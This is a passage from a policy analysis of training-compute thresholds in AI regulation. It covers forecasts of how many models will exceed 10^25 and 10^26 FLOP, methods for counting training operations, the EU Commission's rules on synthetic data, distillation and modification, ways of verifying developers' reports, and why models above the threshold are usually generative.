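Clark predicted in 2024 that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected, because many, including European ones such as Mistral, had already spent more than $10 million on a training run. A year later, the count of about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP supported this prediction.

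Kumar and Manning forecast how quickly the count will grow. They begin with the total computing power devoted to AI, which they expect to grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year, a weighted average of a detailed projection (3.4) and the historical trend in training compute (6.3). They assume developers will use 40% of it to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the next two years, with the largest run each year taking between 5% and 50% of the training total. They divide the training compute among size classes in the same proportions as between 2017 and 2023, then draw models at random until the compute for each class runs out.

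In one forecast, 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% interval), with a median of 165. For 10^26 FLOP, the 90% interval is 45 to 148, with a median of 81. The number of new models above each threshold is also forecast to rise each year.

Their assumptions explain why. In the historical data, a class of models that were each ten times as large received roughly ten times as much compute in total. If each of those models also needs ten times as much compute to train, the two classes contain about the same number of models. In the forecast, this number is around 15 a year for the class just below the largest run. As a rough rule, then, the number of new models above a fixed threshold each year is about 15 for every power of ten between the threshold and the largest run. With a largest run of 10^27 FLOP, about 30 new models a year would exceed 10^25 and about 15 would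 exceed 10^26. Once the largest run reached 10^28, the figures would be about 45 and 30.

Growth at a steady rate from the April 2025 counts to the forecast medians for 2028 would give about 60 models above 10^25 FLOP and 10 above 10^26 in December 2026. This is an interpolation, and the actual counts could be quite different. *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, from the United States Studies Centre in Australia, puts the number that SB 53's compute and revenue thresholds together captured at only three.

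The counts and forecasts only approximate the number of models a law covers. Kumar and Manning's database includes only notable models, such as heavily cited or expensive ones, so it probably misses some, especially well below the frontier. Companies that modify someone else's model may also have duties of their own, which would add to the total. On the other hand, the EU and the US would not regulate a model that its developer offers only in China. Some image and video models may fall outside the EU's definition of general-purpose, and some companies may keep their largest models out of a strictly regulated market.

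Erben and colleagues forecast the number of models above 10^25 FLOP for August 2025 to August 2026, with confidence intervals extending from 25 to 2,007. Based on the upper part of this range, they warn that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold by 2026 and overwhelm the regulator. Kumar and Manning do not expect more than about 300 models until the end of 2028, which makes that less likely. Both forecasts show the number rising, so a regulator with a fixed threshold should expect its caseload to grow every year.

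### A threshold relative to the largest run

Kumar and Manning also examine "frontier-connected" thresholds, which depend on the largest training run so far. A law covering every model within a factor of ten of that run would have set the threshold at 5 × 10^24 FLOP when Gemini Ultra was the largest model, and would raise it to 10^26 once someone had trained a model with 10^27. They forecast that this rule would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. The count remains stable partly because they assume that developers will keep dividing compute between large and small models as before. If many more companies started to train at the largest scale, the count would rise under this rule too.

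A relative threshold fits the AI Act's standard better than a fixed threshold does because that standard rises as the leading models advance. It also fits the advice of Erben and colleagues, who think a compute threshold works best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

Erben and colleagues describe practical disadvantages of tying the threshold to the largest training run. A company planning a run cannot be sure whether it will fall above or below the threshold, because a competitor may finish a larger run in the meantime. The leading laboratories could announce or withhold their figures to move the threshold in their favour. The regulator also needs to know the size of the largest run, and developers seldom publish this figure. They suggest that the threshold could instead follow the overall growth trend of leading models, which a single company would find harder to influence.

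A relative threshold also rises even if smaller models become dangerous. If a 3 × 10^25 FLOP model in 2028 can do what only a 10^27 model could do in 2026, a threshold of one tenth of the largest run would probably exempt the 2028 model. That exemption is intended in a law aimed at the frontier, but it defeats the purpose of a law aimed at a particular ability.

### Raising it or lowering it

A regulator may have reason to lower or raise a fixed threshold. Because training methods improve, it has to lower the number to keep covering a given capability. But it can properly examine only so many models, so as training runs get larger it has to raise the number to keep its workload steady. Erben and colleagues give another reason to raise it, which is that a dangerous ability may stop being dangerous as society adapts, for example by using AI to repair the software flaws that an earlier model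 could exploit.

The two aims soon require very different thresholds. Suppose a law starts at 10^25 FLOP, the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, and the largest runs grow fourfold every year. After two years, a regulator tracking the ability would need a threshold of 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, while one tracking the largest runs would need 1.6 × 10^26, 64 times as high. A legislature that has not chosen between the aims will find good arguments both for lowering the threshold and for raising it.

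Another drawback of lowering the threshold is that it brings in old models. A threshold of 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP would cover the efficient new model that worries the regulator, but also every less efficient model from previous years trained with as much compute. Erben and colleagues suggest that the law might need a date condition, so that the lower threshold applied only to newer models. They would lower the threshold only as a last resort and use other regulatory powers against dangerous models below it.

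Low thresholds are also hard to enforce against developers who hide. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, find that satellites can reliably spot data centres with about 10,000 H100 chips or more, mainly by their cooling equipment. A facility with 1,000 chips is much harder to tell from an ordinary building, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. At Clark's working speed, 145 days is enough for about 10^26 FLOP on 10,000 chips, 10^25 on 1,000 and 10^24 on 100. Enforcing a ban at 10^24 would therefore depend on tracking the chips as they leave the factory, because inspectors could not rely on finding the building. This matters less for reporting laws like California's, whose main targets are large companies that sell their models openly.

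Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They argue that 10^25 covers too many models, including earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk, and that the regulator should focus on as many frontier models as it can evaluate thoroughly. They believe training compute is still growing faster than efficiency, which favours raising the number, but they stress that efficiency at the largest scale is very uncertain because the experiments needed to measure it are too expensive.

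Their argument for a higher number is stronger than their argument for 10^26. By the rough rule above, a threshold of 10^26 covers about 15 new models a year only while the largest run is near 10^27 FLOP. On their estimate of fourfold to fivefold growth, the threshold would need to rise again within about a year. Their argument from capacity concerns evaluations, not notifications, so a law could keep a lower threshold for notifying the regulator and set a higher one for the models that the regulator examines itself. The proposals for international agreements already use two thresholds, one for monitoring or licensing and a higher one for a ban.

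In the summary of their study, Erben and colleagues propose reviews twice a year, which would consider how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved, and what is known about efficiency. Training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, so a threshold meant to last six months should allow for it to double. In the main text, they prefer continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, because breakthroughs tend to come suddenly and a committee that meets at intervals may miss them. But a threshold that can change at any time makes planning difficult for companies, since a training run takes two to six months and a change halfway through could impose duties the developer did not expect. Erben and colleagues therefore want regulators to publish the range in which they expect future thresholds to fall. They also mention minimum periods between changes, with an emergency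 procedure for unexpected advances.

Fixed review schedules also have a weakness, because companies can time their training runs around them. For example, a developer that expects the threshold to fall in July could finish training in June.

Their recommendation does not bind the Commission, whose editors state that the study represents only the opinion of its authors. The recommendation matches the tenfold increase requested in one industry submission. The experts who wrote the Commission's external studies also contributed to its 2025 guidelines, but guidelines can't change the threshold in the Act. The Commission can change it only through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that Article 51 provides for so that the threshold can keep up with the state of the art. The European Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act within three months, and can extend that period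 by another three. If reviews took place twice a year, one revision could still be waiting for approval when the next review began.

American states will soon face the same question. California's Department of Technology must deliver its first recommendation on the definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027. New York's law, which uses the same threshold, takes effect that day.

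## Counting the operations

Developers have to work out whether their models exceed the threshold a legislature chooses. They can estimate the total number of operations from the model's design or from hardware records, and either calculation is short. Deciding which operations to count is harder, and the European Commission and the experts who advised it disagree in several cases.

### From the model's design

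For a standard large language model, in which every token uses every parameter, the European Commission's guidelines give this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula C ≈ 6PD, C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. If the developer goes through the same text several times, D includes every repetition. One model in the guidelines was trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion. For a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12), or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. That is three quarters of the 10^23 FLOP in the Commission's rule of thumb for general-purpose models.

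The 6 is the number of operations that the computer performs for each parameter and each token:

- In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, the computer multiplies the parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum. This takes two operations.
- In the backward pass, which traces the error back through the model, the computer multiplies the parameter by an error signal and adds the result to the signal for the previous layer. This takes two more.
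- It also multiplies the error signal by the incoming number and adds the result to the correction for that parameter, which takes the last two.

Developers sometimes freeze part of a model, leaving its parameters unchanged while they train the rest. A frozen parameter needs no correction, so Erben and colleagues count four operations for it instead of six.

The formula leaves out most of the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others in the same text. The computation attention needs per token grows with the length of the text. Erben and colleagues checked how much this omission matters for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. Most of its training used texts of about 8,000 tokens, and about 5% used texts of about 131,000. The simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%.

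The guidelines allow the shortcut only if the number of parameters is well above a twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. A model with a billion parameters would meet this condition for any input far shorter than 12 billion tokens, so the condition excludes almost nothing. It makes sense only if "number of parameters" refers to the width of the model's layers, which is usually in the thousands.

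Counting every parameter of a mixture-of-experts model causes larger errors, because P must include only the parameters that each token uses. Suppose a model has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them for each token and trains on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives the correct figure of 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP when P is 40 billion, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. It gives 5.4 × 10^25 when P is 600 billion, which is above the threshold.

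Erben and colleagues suggest an even bigger adjustment for BitNet, an experimental design that replaces most multiplications with simpler operations on one-bit numbers. They would reduce the 6 to as little as 0.16. But they derive this from energy savings, and using less energy per operation doesn't reduce the number of operations. Their general advice to count the operations the computer performs is sounder.

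The formula also undercounts the operations in reinforcement learning, where the model writes attempts at a task and the developer then trains it on some or all of them. Writing a token takes only a forward pass, or about two operations per active parameter, but the model may write many more tokens than the developer trains it on. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters writes 10 trillion tokens and the developer trains it on 2 trillion of them. The formula gives 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP for the training but omits the 2 × 10^24 FLOP used to write the tokens.

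### From the hardware

The other method uses the records of the computing cluster:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U the average share of that speed the chips achieved. The European Commission applies the formula to a language model with a billion parameters, whose developer reported 370,000 hours of use on Nvidia H100 chips:

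- 370,000 hours are about 1.33 × 10^9 seconds.
- At a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s, the chips could have performed about 1.32 × 10^24 FLOP in that time.
- The Commission's total is 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about half of this, because it assumes that U is 50%.

The developer had published the hours, but the Commission had to assume that U was 50%. With the 20% to 60% that Erben and colleagues consider typical, the same hours would give between 2.6 × 10^23 and 7.9 × 10^23 FLOP. A developer can measure U for its own cluster, so its estimate should be much more accurate than an outsider's.

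H depends on the number format, and 989 trillion is the H100's speed with 16-bit numbers. The chip is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so a developer that trained with them but used the 16-bit speed would report about half the true total. The Commission counts operations in every format equally. Erben and colleagues support this because, at the same number of operations, a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with 16-bit numbers. They recommend using the speed for the smallest format when processes that share a chip use different formats. This overstates the total.

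The hardware method counts everything that ran on the chips, so it includes the text a model generates during reinforcement learning without needing a special formula. For the same reason, it can't separate training from other work on the same chips. It also misses work on chips that the developer doesn't control, such as queries to another company's model. Erben and colleagues prefer it for regulation because it is simple and reveals less about a developer's methods, but a law that counts some techniques and excludes others needs the design-based method as well. They also advise regulators to accept averages for the whole cluster, because with 100,000 chips some hardware fails about every half hour and logs for every chip would be unmanageable.

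### What belongs in the total

To decide whether a model is general-purpose, the European Commission counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. To decide whether a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk, it uses cumulative training compute, which in principle includes all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. A recital of the AI Act gives pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. California's SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, but it has no comparable list of difficult cases.

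Erben and colleagues propose an "inclusionary by-default" approach. In doubtful cases, a computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Despite the name, these tests leave out some of the computation that the Commission includes.

| Computation | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
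| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Does not count if other models could use the data |
| Generating public synthetic data | Need not count | Does not count |
| Training the teacher model in distillation | Need not count | Does not count |
| Merging models with a common ancestor | The training of the combined models counts | The ancestor counts once, plus the further training of each model |
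| Building a mixture-of-experts model from existing models | The training of all of them counts | Only the model with the most training compute counts |
| Abandoned runs and failed experiments | Need not count | Does not count |
| Tests and red-teaming | Need not count | Does not count |
| Self-play | Counts as private synthetic data | Counts |

Synthetic data is training data produced by another model or an earlier version of the same one. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission counts the compute for all 100, because the developer needed them to find the 10. It does not count the compute for a failed data-generation experiment that only teaches the engineers something. Erben and colleagues would exclude all reusable synthetic data. They compare it to human-written text and point out that an auditor can hardly tell which model produced a given text.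 They acknowledge that the recital mentions synthetic data generation, which makes their exclusion hard to reconcile with the Act.

The Commission's exemption for public data lets a developer lower its count of operations by publishing the data it generated. Publishing may help other researchers, but it does not change what the model has learned. The rule also seems to cover private synthetic data that a developer bought, though the buyer may not know how many samples the seller discarded.

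In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. Neither the Commission nor Erben and colleagues count the teacher's own training, so the student's total can be small even if the teacher's was enormous. This is one reason compute can understate capability. Both do count some of the compute used to run the teacher. The Commission's rule on private synthetic data covers the text the teacher writes for the student. Erben and colleagues exclude reusable text but include the compute for "soft labels", the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token.

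Merging combines the parameters of several models into one. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, uses another 1.5 × 10^24 to train each of two copies further, and merges the copies. Erben and colleagues would count the base once, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25. Adding up the full history of both copies would count the base twice and give 1.9 × 10^25. The guidelines do not cover this overlap, but counting the base once is the natural reading, because the developer performed those operations only once.

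The two approaches differ more on a mixture-of-experts model that a developer builds from ten existing models, each trained separately with 10^25 FLOP. Under the guidelines the total is 10^26. Erben and colleagues would count 10^25, because they expect the combination to draw on abilities the ten models already have. They admit that a developer could hide compute in this way and that regulators might have to change the rule if anyone did.

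Counting only parameter updates isn't enough when a system trains through self-play, generating its data by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 program that surpassed all earlier Go programs without studying human games. Searching through possible continuations took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move, while training on the resulting position took about 10^11. A count of the updates alone would therefore include less than 0.2% of the operations. Erben and colleagues count the search because the positions were tailored to the program's skill at that moment and would have been much less useful for training another model.

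AlphaGo Zero could only play Go, so the EU threshold for general-purpose models would not apply to it. But developers have begun to use similar methods for language models. At AlphaGo Zero's ratio of search to update compute, a model whose updates took 2 × 10^22 FLOP would need more than 10^25 FLOP for the search.

To reduce paperwork, Erben and colleagues would let developers leave out minor techniques that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks about them. They illustrate this with Tülu 405B, which the research institute AllenAI made from a Llama model. In one stage, AllenAI showed the model pairs of answers and trained it to prefer the better answer in each pair. This stage took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with about 4 × 10^25 for the original model, and raised Tülu's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2.

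The exemption makes sense for a stage that small, but 20% is a generous limit. Erben and colleagues report that DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training, mainly to improve its reasoning. Under their rule, a developer whose model took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP could leave out 18% of that, count only 9 × 10^24, and stay below the EU threshold. The Commission did not adopt the exemption.

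### Modifying someone else's model

Many companies take another developer's model and train it further. Under the European Commission's guidelines, such a company becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

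Suppose the original model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a third of which is 10^25. A company that fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^24 FLOP does not become a provider, but one that uses 1.2 × 10^25 does. Because the original model poses systemic risk under the Act, the modified one does too, and that provider has to notify the European Commission and assess the risks. The Commission explains in its answers to frequently asked questions that the provider's technical documentation only has to cover the modification and the new training data.

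The Commission chose a fraction because the compute needed to train a model on a given amount of new data rises with the model's size. With a fixed number, companies that modify large models would cross the threshold after training on much less new data than companies that modify small ones.

If a company can neither find out nor estimate the compute of the original model, its limit is a third of the relevant threshold instead. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original poses systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not. These limits are often much lower than a third of the original's actual compute. If an original that does not pose systemic risk took 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a company that knows this can use up to 1.7 × 10^24, about 50 times as much as one that doesn't.

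The rule also seems to leave a gap just below the EU threshold. Suppose the original model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another company adds 2 × 10^24, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25. The company used less than a third of the original compute, so it is not the modified model's provider, and the original developer did not make the modification. On a plain reading, nobody has to notify the Commission. Erben and colleagues would require a notification in such cases once it is reasonably certain that the original training and later additions will together exceed the threshold.

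The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. Small modifications can still matter, because fine-tuning can strengthen a particular ability with very little compute. The threshold is only an indicator, so the Commission could assess such a case individually, but the guidelines give companies little reason to expect this.

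### Estimates close to a threshold

The European Commission lets providers choose their method, as long as they believe that the estimate is accurate to within 30% and document their assumptions. An estimate of 9 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore correspond to a true total anywhere between 6.3 × 10^24 and 1.17 × 10^25, a range that includes the EU threshold of 10^25. For any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the true total could be on either side of the threshold, so two honest developers with identical models could reach opposite conclusions. The guidelines apply the threshold to the estimate itself, not to the upper end of its range. A developer whose estimate is just below the threshold therefore does not have to notify the Commission, although it must keep monitoring its compute.

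Erben and colleagues propose to reduce the room for choice by requiring both estimates and comparing their average with the threshold. For 23 models, they found that the two methods' results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The main text of their study uses the geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two estimates, while the annex uses the harmonic mean, which is slightly lower whenever the estimates differ.

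The choice of average can change the outcome for a model near the threshold. Suppose the design-based estimate is 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP and the hardware-based estimate is 1.19 × 10^25. The geometric mean is about 1.01 × 10^25, just above the EU threshold, and the harmonic mean is about 9.9 × 10^24, just below it. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that trusts the design-based estimate may report 8.5 × 10^24 and skip the notification. A drafter who follows the study's proposal needs to specify which average to use, and probably also which estimate to use if the two are far apart.

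### When a developer knows

The European Commission expects providers to estimate a model's cumulative training compute, including planned post-training, before the large pretraining run starts. A provider's two weeks for notifying the Commission can therefore begin before training does. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking its actual and expected compute throughout the model's life. If it estimated 8 × 10^24 FLOP in March and decides in September to add 3 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, the two weeks start when it makes that decision.

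Erben and colleagues describe what a developer knows at each stage before training. Three to twelve months ahead, it has a rough idea of the model's size and of the computing capacity it will have. One to three months ahead, it has an architecture, and two to six weeks ahead, it tests the design on smaller models. They recommend notification once the developer has committed the chips, when the estimate is reliable and most of the compute is still unused.

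This works for a training run with a clear beginning. But some developers may move towards updating their models continuously, which would leave no single moment of commitment. Erben and colleagues suggest that the duty could begin when the developer commits to a training programme that it expects to exceed the threshold within a set period. The regulator would choose the length of that period.

The notification must give the estimate in FLOP, to two significant figures, and describe the method. Reporting two figures is more precise than a 30% margin allows, but it lets the regulator see how close a model is to the threshold. Erben and colleagues would also ask for the number and type of chips, the expected training time and share of peak speed, and basic facts about the architecture, so that officials could repeat the calculation. They propose further notices when training ends and when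 the model is final. A provider may argue in its notice that the model poses no systemic risk, but its duties still apply unless the Commission agrees.

### Checking the figures

Regulators still depend almost entirely on what developers report. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the rules in the EU, the US and the UK and found no independent technical means of confirming a reported total or finding an undeclared run. In the EU, the Commission has had the legal power since 2 August 2026 to demand information and to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk.

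Officials can use the answers to compare a provider's hardware figures with its model's design. Erben and colleagues would treat a more than tenfold difference as evidence of non-compliance, but they note that honest estimates can differ twofold. Officials would therefore detect a grossly false report, but not one from a provider that used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and reported 9 × 10^24.

The two figures are also not fully independent, because developers often calculate U from the number of tokens the cluster processes per second and the operations the model needs for each token. The hardware formula then reduces to the design formula, and the two totals agree even if the developer has left tokens out of both. Comparing them is a useful check only if the developer measures U on the chips.

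Electricity use gives a separate estimate of compute, and providers already have to document their models' known or estimated energy consumption. Officials could also look for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, although a better training method would have the same effect. An employee who knows the real figure may be the best source. Erben and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers, and Mätzler reports that the AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool.

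Cloud companies' records could reveal undeclared training runs, but a developer can split its work between several companies or use its own data centre. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested the software against developers who disguise their work.

A counter on the chip itself would be more direct. Nvidia's H100 already counts floating-point operations, but its counters are meant for debugging, and Ansari considers them weak protection against a developer who wants to cheat. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. If development began now, regulators could not rely on such meters before the middle of 2032.

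## Why a system above the threshold is probably generative

Nearly every model known to have been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP generates text, images or video. The operation count alone doesn't guarantee this, since a developer could spend the same number of operations on a chess program or a weather forecast. The reasons are the data that such large runs need, the track record of the training methods and the price of computing. How far a drafter can rely on this pattern depends on what "generative" means.

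### Training method, ability and product

People who call a large model generative often conflate three claims: that its developer trained it to predict its training data, that it can produce new content, and that its developer sells it for that purpose.

For most language models, the training method brings the ability with it. A model that has learned to predict the next token assigns a probability to every possible token, given the ones before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole text:

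P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A computer can use the same probabilities to write new text. It picks one token at random, weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text, runs the model again and repeats. Many image and video generators work in a related way. The training program adds random noise to a picture, and the model learns to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the computer starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step.

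Some models learn by prediction and still write badly. BERT, which Google released in 2018, learned to fill in words hidden in the middle of sentences. It uses the words on both sides of a gap, which makes it good at sorting and matching text but poorly suited to writing a page from beginning to end. Other models produce content without being trained to predict missing parts of their data. For example, a developer can train an image generator against a second network that learns to distinguish generated pictures from real photographs. The generator improves by producing pictures that the second network misclassifies as real.

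A product may not be generative even if the model behind it is. A bank might use a large language model only to sort complaints into categories, although the same model could write a novel. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) counts some models that predict protein sequences as language models. Such a model can write new sequences, but its customers are laboratories, and few people would call it a content generator.

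The amount of compute used to train a system is good evidence of how it was trained, and therefore of whether it can generate content. But it is poor evidence of what the product does, because a company can change the product without any more training.

### The argument

The case for expecting a model above the threshold to be generative has four premises:

1. A run of 10^25 FLOP or more normally needs trillions of tokens of training data.
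2. People cannot label data on that scale, whereas a model that predicts its own data has a training target at every token.
3. Developers prefer to spend such sums on a method whose results they can foresee, and generative pretraining has a long record of error falling predictably as compute rises.
4. A run that costs tens of millions of dollars is easier to repay with a model that serves many uses, and a model that generates text can serve more uses than one with a fixed set of answers.

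If these premises are true, the developer of a model above the threshold probably pretrained it to predict its data, and the model can probably produce new content. This is only probable because the premises describe current technology and the current market, and either could change.

### Trillions of training targets

The amount of data follows from the approximation C ≈ 6PD and the ratio of tokens to parameters. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that a language model makes the best use of a given amount of compute when it is trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting D = 20P gives C ≈ 120P², so P ≈ √(C ÷ 120).

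| Training compute | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 29 billion | 580 billion |
| 10^25 FLOP | 290 billion | 5.8 trillion |
| 10^26 FLOP | 910 billion | 18 trillion |

Parameters and tokens both grow with the square root of compute, so a run with ten times the compute needs about 3.2 times as many of each.

Many developers use more data than this, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run afterwards. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which corresponds to 15.6 trillion tokens, or 39 per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would have needed only 11.3 trillion. Developers can also collect less data by training on it several times, but the model usually learns less from each repetition.

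No hand-labelled collection comes near these sizes. ImageNet, the best-known set of labelled pictures, has about 14 million. If a model splits each picture into 256 patches and treats each patch as a token, the set comes to 3.6 billion tokens, about 1/1,600 of what a 10^25 FLOP run needs. Reaching 5.8 trillion tokens would take about 23 billion labelled pictures. At one cent per label, a low price for careful work, the labels would cost about $230 million, more than twenty times Clark's 2024 estimate for the computing. If every token needed its own label, the cost would be $58 billion.

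The largest exceptions rely on software for much of the labelling. Google's ViT-22B, which classifies images, was trained on about four billion images labelled partly by software. Rahman and colleagues found no other non-generative vision model near the compute frontier in 2024.

Next-token prediction doesn't need separately labelled answers, because the text supplies them. A collection of 5.8 trillion tokens contains about 5.8 trillion answers. The EU's legislators relied on a similar link between scale and self-supervision. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) quotes their recital that models with at least a billion parameters and trained using "self-supervision at scale" should count as general.

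This part of the argument counts against classifiers that depend on human annotators, but not against every other kind of model. A shopping site collects a label each time a customer clicks on a recommendation, and a Go program can generate its own games and learn from who won. Both get their training targets without paid annotators, so the other premises have to show that such systems are unlikely to exceed the threshold.

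### Predictable returns

Scaling laws let a developer forecast the prediction error of a 10^25 FLOP model from much smaller versions, before paying for the large one. A company that must commit thousands of chips for months has good reason to prefer a method with predictable results to one that might stop improving.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the log-perplexity of the company's models on text they did not see in training. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the token that actually comes next. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the newest models below 0.8. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual for this measure, the average probabilities (geometric means) for the correct token are about 37%, 40% and more than 45%.

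The record isn't a pure test of scaling, because methods and data improved as compute grew. OpenAI also acknowledges that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. But developers could foresee that error would fall, and that was enough to make the next run a reasonable bet.

Researchers have also measured scaling curves for other kinds of model, including image classifiers, but generative pretraining has the further advantage that the gains from improving at its task are hard to exhaust. Ten times more compute would add little commercial value to a Go program that already beats every human, whereas a model that predicts text somewhat better may also write better programs or answer harder questions.

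### Repaying the cost

According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, a model at the 10^25 FLOP scale cost tens of millions of dollars to train as of 2025, and the most advanced models cost hundreds of millions. Spending on the largest runs was growing 2.4-fold a year. These costs are higher than Clark's rental-based figures, but on either estimate few organisations could spend that much without expecting a return. Of the 81 models above 10^23 FLOP that Rahman and colleagues listed in 2024, companies developed 71 on their own, universities developed 2, companies and universities developed 6 together, and government institutions developed 2.

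A developer can recover the cost of producing a model by selling it to many kinds of customer. Bommasani and colleagues describe foundation models as expensive to produce but able to power many applications, and distinguish the recent wave of generative AI from older tools such as spam filters.

General-purpose systems tend to be generative because an output such as text can serve many tasks. A spam filter chooses between two answers, and giving it a new task means collecting new labels and training it again. A model that writes text can answer "spam", translate the email, draft a reply or write a program that deletes it. Customers can specify a new task in a sentence, so the developer can spread the cost of one training run over uses it didn't plan for.

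But this argument directly shows only that large models will tend to earn a lot of money, and a narrow model can do that too if its market is big enough. A program that only chooses advertisements for a social network may bring in billions of dollars a year. The cost of training is a good reason to doubt that anyone will train a chess program with 10^26 FLOP, but an advertising company might still find it worthwhile to train a recommender on that scale.

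### What Epoch AI's database contains

Epoch AI records what each model in its database is for, which makes it possible to check the argument at each threshold.

By April 2024, Rahman and colleagues had identified 81 models above 10^23 FLOP, of which 69 were language models and 5 were vision-language models. The other 7, about 9%, were trained only on audio, images or games. By October of that year, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) listed 221 models, 127 known to exceed 10^23 FLOP and 94 that probably did. Language models made up 198 of the 221, including 30 that also accepted images. The other 23 were for image and video generation, biology, robotics and games.

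By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Thirty were language or multimodal models, such as GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B. The other three, OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 and Veo 3, generated video. Epoch AI also searched for audio, biology and game-playing models of this size and found none.

The same list contained xAI's Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, both above the 10^26 mark. Both generate text, as does Grok 4, whose training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is the largest known according to a 2026 summary by Epoch AI.

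| Threshold | Date of count | Models | Language or multimodal | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^23 FLOP | April 2024 | 81 | 74 (91%) | 7 trained only on audio, images or games |
| More than 10^23 FLOP | October 2024 | 221 | 198 (90%) | 23 for images, video, biology, robotics or games |
| More than 10^25 FLOP | Mid-2025 | 33 | 30 (91%) | 3 video generators |
| More than 10^26 FLOP | Mid-2025, with Grok 4 added | 3 | 3 (100%) | None |

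The proportion of generative models is higher than the proportion of language models, because some of the others generate pictures or video. If practically all the language models could generate text, at least about 90% of models at the 10^23 FLOP threshold were generative in October 2024. At 10^25 FLOP, all the known models were generative.

Language is much less dominant among smaller models. Malik's *70 Years of AI*, a student analysis of Epoch AI's whole database, found that language models made up 47% of the total, biology models 12% and vision models 11%. The database goes back to 1950, so the age of the models explains part of the difference. The difference still fits the argument, since a vision or biology project can do well with modest compute and a limited data set, while very large runs favour the method that has trillions of targets to learn from.

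Being above the threshold is good evidence that a model is generative, but the reverse inference is very weak. Stable Diffusion 3, a well-known image generator, took less than 10^23 FLOP to train, and Epoch AI found no image generator above 10^25.

The counts are out of date. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), at least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 FLOP by May 2025. Even if none of the models added since October 2024 were language models, the 198 language models already counted would still make up 61% of the total. For 10^25 FLOP, the interpolation from Kumar and Manning's forecast gives about 60 models in December 2026, so nearly half may be missing from the list of 33. Even if all the missing models were non-generative, which is very unlikely, generative models would still be a small majority.

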